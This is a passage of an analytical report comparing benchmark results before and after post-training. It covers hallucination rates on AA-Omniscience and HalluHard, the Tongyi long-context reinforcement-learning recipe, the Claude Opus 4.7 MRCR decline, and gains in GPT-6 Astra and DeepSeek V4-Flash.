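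Opus 5 gave about ten more right answers per 100 questions and about three more wrong ones. Its hallucination rate rose mostly because the rate is calculated only over the questions it didn't answer correctly, and there were fewer of those. As with Fable and Carbon, whether this counts as a decline depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Claude Fable's hallucination rate may have changed more. arrowtsx.dev gives Fable 5 a rate of 48% in June, and Fable 5.1's September scores imply about 73% on the same version of the test. That would be a large rise for what the version number suggests is a minor update. However, both versions could pass some questions to another model, and part of the rise could be due to differences in how often they did so or in reasoning effort.

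These cases show that an official release does not always hallucinate less than its preview. A company may accept more guessing in exchange for other improvements, such as better performance on agent tasks or more correct answers. It may also not notice the change if it tracks only the overall score.

### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

A model trained to decline short factual questions may still make things up when a user asks for a detailed explanation. GLM-5.2, for example, had a hallucination rate of 28% on AA-Omniscience, but its rate without web search was 74.8% on HalluHard, which checks the claims and citations in long answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking's rate on HalluHard was 46.8%, also without web search.

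No AA-Omniscience figure is available for GPT-5.4, but its successor, GPT-5.5, had a rate of 86%, three times GLM-5.2's. If GPT-5.4's rate was similar, the two tests rank the companies' models in opposite orders.

The reversal is partly due to the AA-Omniscience formula. The table also shows wrong answers as a share of all questions and as a share of attempts, with partly correct answers counted as declined. The accuracy for GPT-5.5 is from the spring leaderboard, and the figures for V4-Pro are for the preview.

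| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions (derived) | Wrong, share of attempts (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 25% | 28% | 21% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | 36% | 19% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 43% (derived) | 94% | 53% | 55% |

GLM-5.2 has the lowest hallucination rate of the four because it declined, or answered only partly correctly, more than half of the questions. When it did answer, though, it was wrong more often than GPT-5.5. Such caution helps less on HalluHard, where a model's main score is the share of its claims that are hallucinated. A model can lower that rate by leaving out doubtful claims, but it gets no credit for a reply that makes no claim.

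Knowledge also matters more on HalluHard when a model cannot search, because it has to cite papers and court cases from memory. GLM-5.2 answered only a quarter of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, so it could probably recall fewer sources. The instructions also differ, so a model that has learned to admit ignorance when told to on AA-Omniscience may still give a citation it does not remember when asked for sources on HalluHard.

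GLM's added caution may also have lowered its hallucination rate on HalluHard from an even higher level, but nobody can tell without results for GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 on that test. To check whether an improvement carries over from one test to another, researchers need results for both versions of a model on both tests, but most published comparisons have only one version on one of the tests.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the error rate fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro by 35% on the FACTS test of answers from memory and by 55% on the FACTS test that allows web search. Gemini 3 Pro still had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience. These results are compatible because a model can answer more questions correctly and still guess at nearly all the others.

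Single examples are much weaker evidence. arrowtsx.dev gave V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 a programming request with contradictory requirements. V4-Pro reasoned for nearly four minutes and wrote code that could not work as specified, while GLM-5.2 pointed out the problem after 12 seconds. This is what one would expect from their AA-Omniscience rates, but it was a single request that each model answered only once, and another try could easily have turned out differently.

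### Evidence from live use

The best test of a retrained model would assign real conversations at random to the old and new versions. Graders would then check a sample of the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Companies already run similar experiments for other purposes. In its August tests, OpenAI found that Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, but it saw no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments. Results from a prompt set can therefore differ from results in live use. OpenAI relied on its three prompt sets to measure factual errors.

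Full Fact was asking chatbots daily questions when DeepSeek released the official V4-Pro in its app and on its website on 13 August. Comparing DeepSeek's answers before and after that date could provide independent evidence of the update's effect in the finished product. The results would be hard to interpret, since there were only 22 questions and changes to web search could also affect the answers.

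A modest improvement would be hard to detect in ordinary use. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers contain a factual error. If an update cut errors by 60%, as on OpenAI's prompts, graders would need about 590 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the update cut errors by 12%, as DeepSeek's retraining did on AA-Omniscience, they would need about 19,500 from each.

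## Whether further training improves the use of long inputs

Further training can help a model use long documents better, but the gains depend heavily on what the training rewards. In one well-documented experiment, training on long documents raised a model's average long-context score by ten points, and more than half of the gain came from a single test that resembled a training task. Some updates to commercial models have improved long-context performance, and others have worsened it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored more than 30 points below Opus 4.6 on MRCR, which tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart, while GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score.

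### What limits the use of long inputs

*A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models via On-Policy Optimization* (2026) lists several obstacles, including attention dilution, unfamiliar positions and exposure bias.

Attention sets how much each token counts when the model processes another one. The shares add up to 100%, so every extra token competes with the useful ones. Suppose one useful token has an attention score that is s higher than the scores of n other tokens, which are all equal. Its share is

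eˢ / (eˢ + n)

When s is 7 and there are 1,000 other tokens, the useful token gets 52% of the attention. With a million other tokens, it gets 0.1%, and s would have to rise to about 14 to restore its share. The loss is less severe than this in real models because they have many attention heads. Post-training can help by widening the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant text.

A model also has to represent where tokens are in relation to each other. It learns this from sequences up to a certain length, so it hasn't been trained on greater distances. Developers mostly deal with this before post-training, as DeepSeek did when it lengthened V4's pretraining sequences in steps to a million tokens. The model's design also limits what post-training can do. If a model compresses earlier text, post-training can change what the compressed version keeps but not its size.

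Exposure bias arises because a model always continues text written by others during pretraining but continues its own text in use. If it relies on the wrong draft of a lease early in its reasoning, everything after that may build on the mistake. Reinforcement learning addresses this directly because it trains the model on its own answers.

Good training examples are scarce as well. According to *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, people struggle to write hard questions about texts longer than 32,000 tokens and to check the answers thoroughly. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) says that reinforcement learning requires an extremely large amount of computation as inputs grow, because the model must generate many answers to each long input.

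### How reinforcement learning on long documents works

The Tongyi team started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion weights, and trained it as follows:

1. Language models wrote questions whose answers depend on facts scattered across several documents. For questions about figures, software collected tables from many reports into one database and calculated the answer with a query.
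2. The team added irrelevant documents to make the text longer. It discarded questions that a model could answer without the source document, and questions that a model never got right once the irrelevant text was there. About 14,100 of 42,700 examples survived the filtering.
3. The model answered each question eight times. A simple rule checked whether the answer contained the correct one, and if that check failed, a second model judged it.
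4. As in TruthRL, training favoured answers with above-average rewards. If three of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.375. Dividing by the typical spread of rewards for that type of task, say 0.5, gives each right answer a weight of +1.25 and each wrong one −0.75.
5. The team repeated this with longer inputs, first up to 20,000 tokens, then 60,000 and finally 120,000. In the last of these stages, the eight answers to one question could add up to 400,000 tokens.

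In the fourth step, penalizing a wrong answer also penalized the correct searching it contained. A model has to find the right passages before it can answer a question about a long document, so right and wrong answers often share many steps. On a 100-point scale, the overlap in wording between right and wrong answers was 45 for questions about financial reports, compared with 28 for competition mathematics. The team therefore ignored below-average answers whenever the model's output became too random, and brought them back when it became too predictable. In a test on a smaller model, this raised the average score by 6.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the standard method.

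*LoongRL* (2025) makes its questions harder by hiding them in the long text. The prompt gives the model only a starting key, such as "A7", which points to another key in the text, and the chain eventually leads to the real question. The model has to follow the chain to find the question and then answer it from the same text, so it can't succeed by looking for words that match the prompt.

### Which scores rose

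The table shows the Tongyi model's scores on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens before training, after the first stage and at the end.

| | Before | After training on up to 20,000 tokens | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 51.3 | 76.4 | 83.0 |
| CorpusQA | 71.6 | 75.6 | 81.3 |
| LongBench v2 | 49.1 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| Frames (questions across Wikipedia pages) | 70.3 | 73.8 | 74.8 |
| DocMath (calculations from financial reports) | 62.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
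| LongBench v1 questions | 67.1 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Average | 61.9 | 69.6 | 71.8 |

MRCR accounts for more than half of the average gain. Some of the gain on MRCR probably comes from practice on a similar task, because the training data included questions about details hidden in long conversations. The average gain on the other five tests was 5.5 points, which is a better guide than the overall average to how much such training helps with tasks it did not include.

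Some gains extended to inputs much longer than those used in training. LongBench v2 inputs average about 85,000 tokens, but all the improvement on that test came from the first stage, when no training input exceeded 20,000 tokens. CorpusQA scores, however, kept improving as the training inputs grew longer. *GoLongRL* (2026) trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights at a context length of 160,000 tokens and also found that the gains on MRCR and CorpusQA carried over to longer inputs.

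For texts too long for the context window, the Tongyi team had the model read one chunk at a time and keep notes. Training raised the model's score with this method from 4 to 23 on MRCR inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, and from 10 to 14 on CorpusQA collections of four million tokens. Even after training, the model failed most of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 on the same MRCR inputs by reading them whole.

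A training stage devoted to keeping notes also lowered the model's average score on ordinary long inputs from 71.6 to 68.5, and its LongBench v2 score by almost ten points. The team recovered most of the loss by merging the model's weights from before and after that stage, then training the merged model further on ordinary long inputs.

Long-document training did little harm to other abilities. The final model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, went from 81.0 to 81.3. Its score on LongMemEval, which tests memory of long conversations, rose from 60.8 to 76.4, although the training tasks also included conversation memory. Scores rose on three of four tests of agent memory and fell on the other. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), which rewards a model for collecting useful evidence as well as for its final answer, also found no clear loss on MMLU-Pro. The recipe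 from the paper that lists the obstacles above improved a model with 1.7 billion weights without lowering its average score on short inputs.

*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is collecting training data that is varied enough, and criticises some earlier work for relying on a single artificial task. Variety matters for hallucination too. The Tongyi team rewarded correct answers and removed questions that the model could never answer, so the reward did not teach it to say when a document does not contain the answer. Similar rewards in mathematics made models worse at declining unanswerable problems. A model trained this way might find more facts but still invent the missing ones. The main results do not include a separate fabrication rate, which would show whether this happens.

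### Claude Opus 4.7 and the dispute over MRCR

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 as a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, rose from 53.4% to 64.3%, but its MRCR scores fell sharply. The table combines MRCR results with those for both kinds of GraphWalks question in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
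|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, up to 256,000 tokens | 91.9% | 59.2% | not reported |
| MRCR, up to a million tokens | 78.3% | 32.2% | not reported |
| GraphWalks, several steps, 256,000 tokens | 61.1% | 76.9% | 85.9% |
| GraphWalks, several steps, a million tokens | 16.3% | 40.3% | 68.1% |
| GraphWalks, direct links, 256,000 tokens | 95.4% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| GraphWalks, direct links, a million tokens | 48.6% | 56.6% | 83.3% |

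Compared with its predecessor, Opus 4.7 was worse at picking out one of eight similar requests in a long input but better at following links, scoring higher on three of the four GraphWalks measures.

On GraphWalks questions that take several steps, Opus 4.6 scored 16.3% with million-token inputs, and Opus 4.7 scored 40.3%. This improvement is easy to miss because Anthropic changed how it reports the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives a "1M" score of 38.7% at maximum effort, but half of those problems were only 256,000 tokens long, so that score isn't comparable with Opus 4.7's.

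An Anthropic employee defended the result on social media, saying that MRCR piles up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long inputs, and that GraphWalks is a better guide to applied reasoning. The employee added that Anthropic had kept MRCR in the Opus 4.7 system card for honesty but was phasing it out, and that the model had done very well on long programming tasks inside the company. Anthropic had already left MRCR out of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, before it published the bad score, though it could have known about the score by then.

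The reply is more convincing for programming than for other uses. In the ATLAS comparison, a model's MRCR ranking was a poor predictor of its ranking on programming but a better predictor for question answering and conversation memory. People who work with successive drafts of a contract need a model to tell similar passages apart, which GraphWalks does not test. The lists of links between random codes in GraphWalks are also no closer to everyday documents than the poems in MRCR.

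### Did Opus 4.7 just think less?

In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi suggests that Opus 4.6 got its MRCR score with a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support. Opus 4.7 adjusts the number of reasoning tokens itself, and users can now only raise or lower the general effort level.

The published figures rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because Opus 4.6 did not need a fixed reasoning budget. It scored 91.9% with a fixed budget of 64,000 tokens and 93.0% when it set its own amount of reasoning at maximum effort. At a million tokens, the scores were 78.3% and 76.0%. Opus 4.7 may still have used less reasoning on these questions than Opus 4.6 did, as thezvi suspects it does on other tasks. The number of reasoning tokens each model used on MRCR would help settle this.

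A change in how Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens could also have contributed. Anthropic says the same text can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, so if both models received the same conversations, a 256,000-token input for Opus 4.6 could have been about 346,000 tokens for Opus 4.7. This extra length is unlikely to explain a fall to 59.2%, because Opus 4.6 still scored 78.3% on inputs of more than 500,000 tokens. It may matter more near a million tokens, where it could push some conversations over the context window's limit.

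The new way of splitting text also makes Opus 4.7 a poor test of the effect of post-training alone. Its knowledge cutoff moved from May 2025 to January 2026, which suggests that Anthropic changed or extended its pretraining. Outsiders cannot tell which change lowered the MRCR score, or whether Anthropic knowingly gave up some retrieval ability to improve programming.

Some early users reported good results on long inputs despite Opus 4.7's low MRCR score. One reported programming sessions of 400,000 to 500,000 tokens without trouble, and another said the model was the first to consistently understand a long unpublished story full of characters who lie to each other. A company quoted in Anthropic's launch post said the model had the most consistent long-context performance of any it had tested. However, Anthropic chose that quotation, and other users complained of more hallucinations, so these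 accounts mainly show that a model with a low MRCR score can still do well on some long tasks.

Anthropic did not report MRCR scores for later Claude models. Its only long-context test for Opus 4.8 was GraphWalks. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, replaced GraphWalks with ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The model works in up to five episodes, each with a fresh window of up to a million tokens, and continues from the code it has already written. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one episode and 93% after five, compared with 80% and 90% for Opus 4.8. ProgramBench is closer to real programming work, but a model can pass by writing good code and rereading it, so the score does not show whether the model could find the right clause among eight similar contracts.

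### GPT-6 Astra and a nearly perfect score

OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction on MRCR. OpenAI reports these scores for the version with eight similar requests:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to a million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

At the longer range, the gap between Astra's score and a perfect one was about 86% smaller than Sol's. This shows that the weakness MRCR measures can be greatly reduced. The gain can't be credited to post-training on this evidence, because OpenAI describes Astra as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Each score is also the model's best at any effort setting, so part of the gain could come from how well each model uses extra reasoning. To isolate the effect of post-training, OpenAI would have to test two checkpoints with the same pretraining at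 the same effort setting.

Models that score 100% can also differ in ability. One might be at its limit with eight similar requests, while another could handle 80. MRCR measures how closely the model's copy matches the correct text, so a high score doesn't show whether the model can draw conclusions from several passages or recognise that a passage is missing. MRCR is the only long-context test in Astra's launch table, which gives no MRCR scores for Claude models. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish results from different long-context tests, so readers cannot compare their newest models directly.

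### DeepSeek V4-Flash before and after retraining

Comparing the July release of DeepSeek's V4-Flash with the April preview is closer to a controlled test, because both versions have the same size, architecture and million-token window. Artificial Analysis ran both on AA-LCR, its test of answering questions about sets of real documents, and on two tests of agent work.

| | April preview | July release |
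|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 63% | 66% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 62% | 79% |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 23% | 31% |

The three-point rise on AA-LCR could easily be chance. The test has about 100 questions, so the score would rise by three points if, for example, ten answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. A difference of that size is common between two runs of the same model. The test left room for a larger gain, since the best models later scored far higher on a revised version.

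V4-Flash's AA-LCR score, like its hallucination rate, improved much less than its performance on agent tasks. The Tongyi results suggest that training aimed at long documents could have helped more. But agent tasks also require a model to keep track of a long history of commands and results, so some of the 17-point gain on Terminal-Bench could come from better use of earlier context. That improvement would not show up on AA-LCR if the skill did not carry over to documents.

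AA-LCR inputs are also about a tenth as long as V4-Flash's window, so the retraining could have improved or damaged recall at 500,000 tokens without affecting this score. Running MRCR and GraphWalks on both checkpoints, at several lengths and the same effort setting, would show whether performance changed at those lengths and whether the retraining produced the same kind of trade-off as in Opus 4.7.
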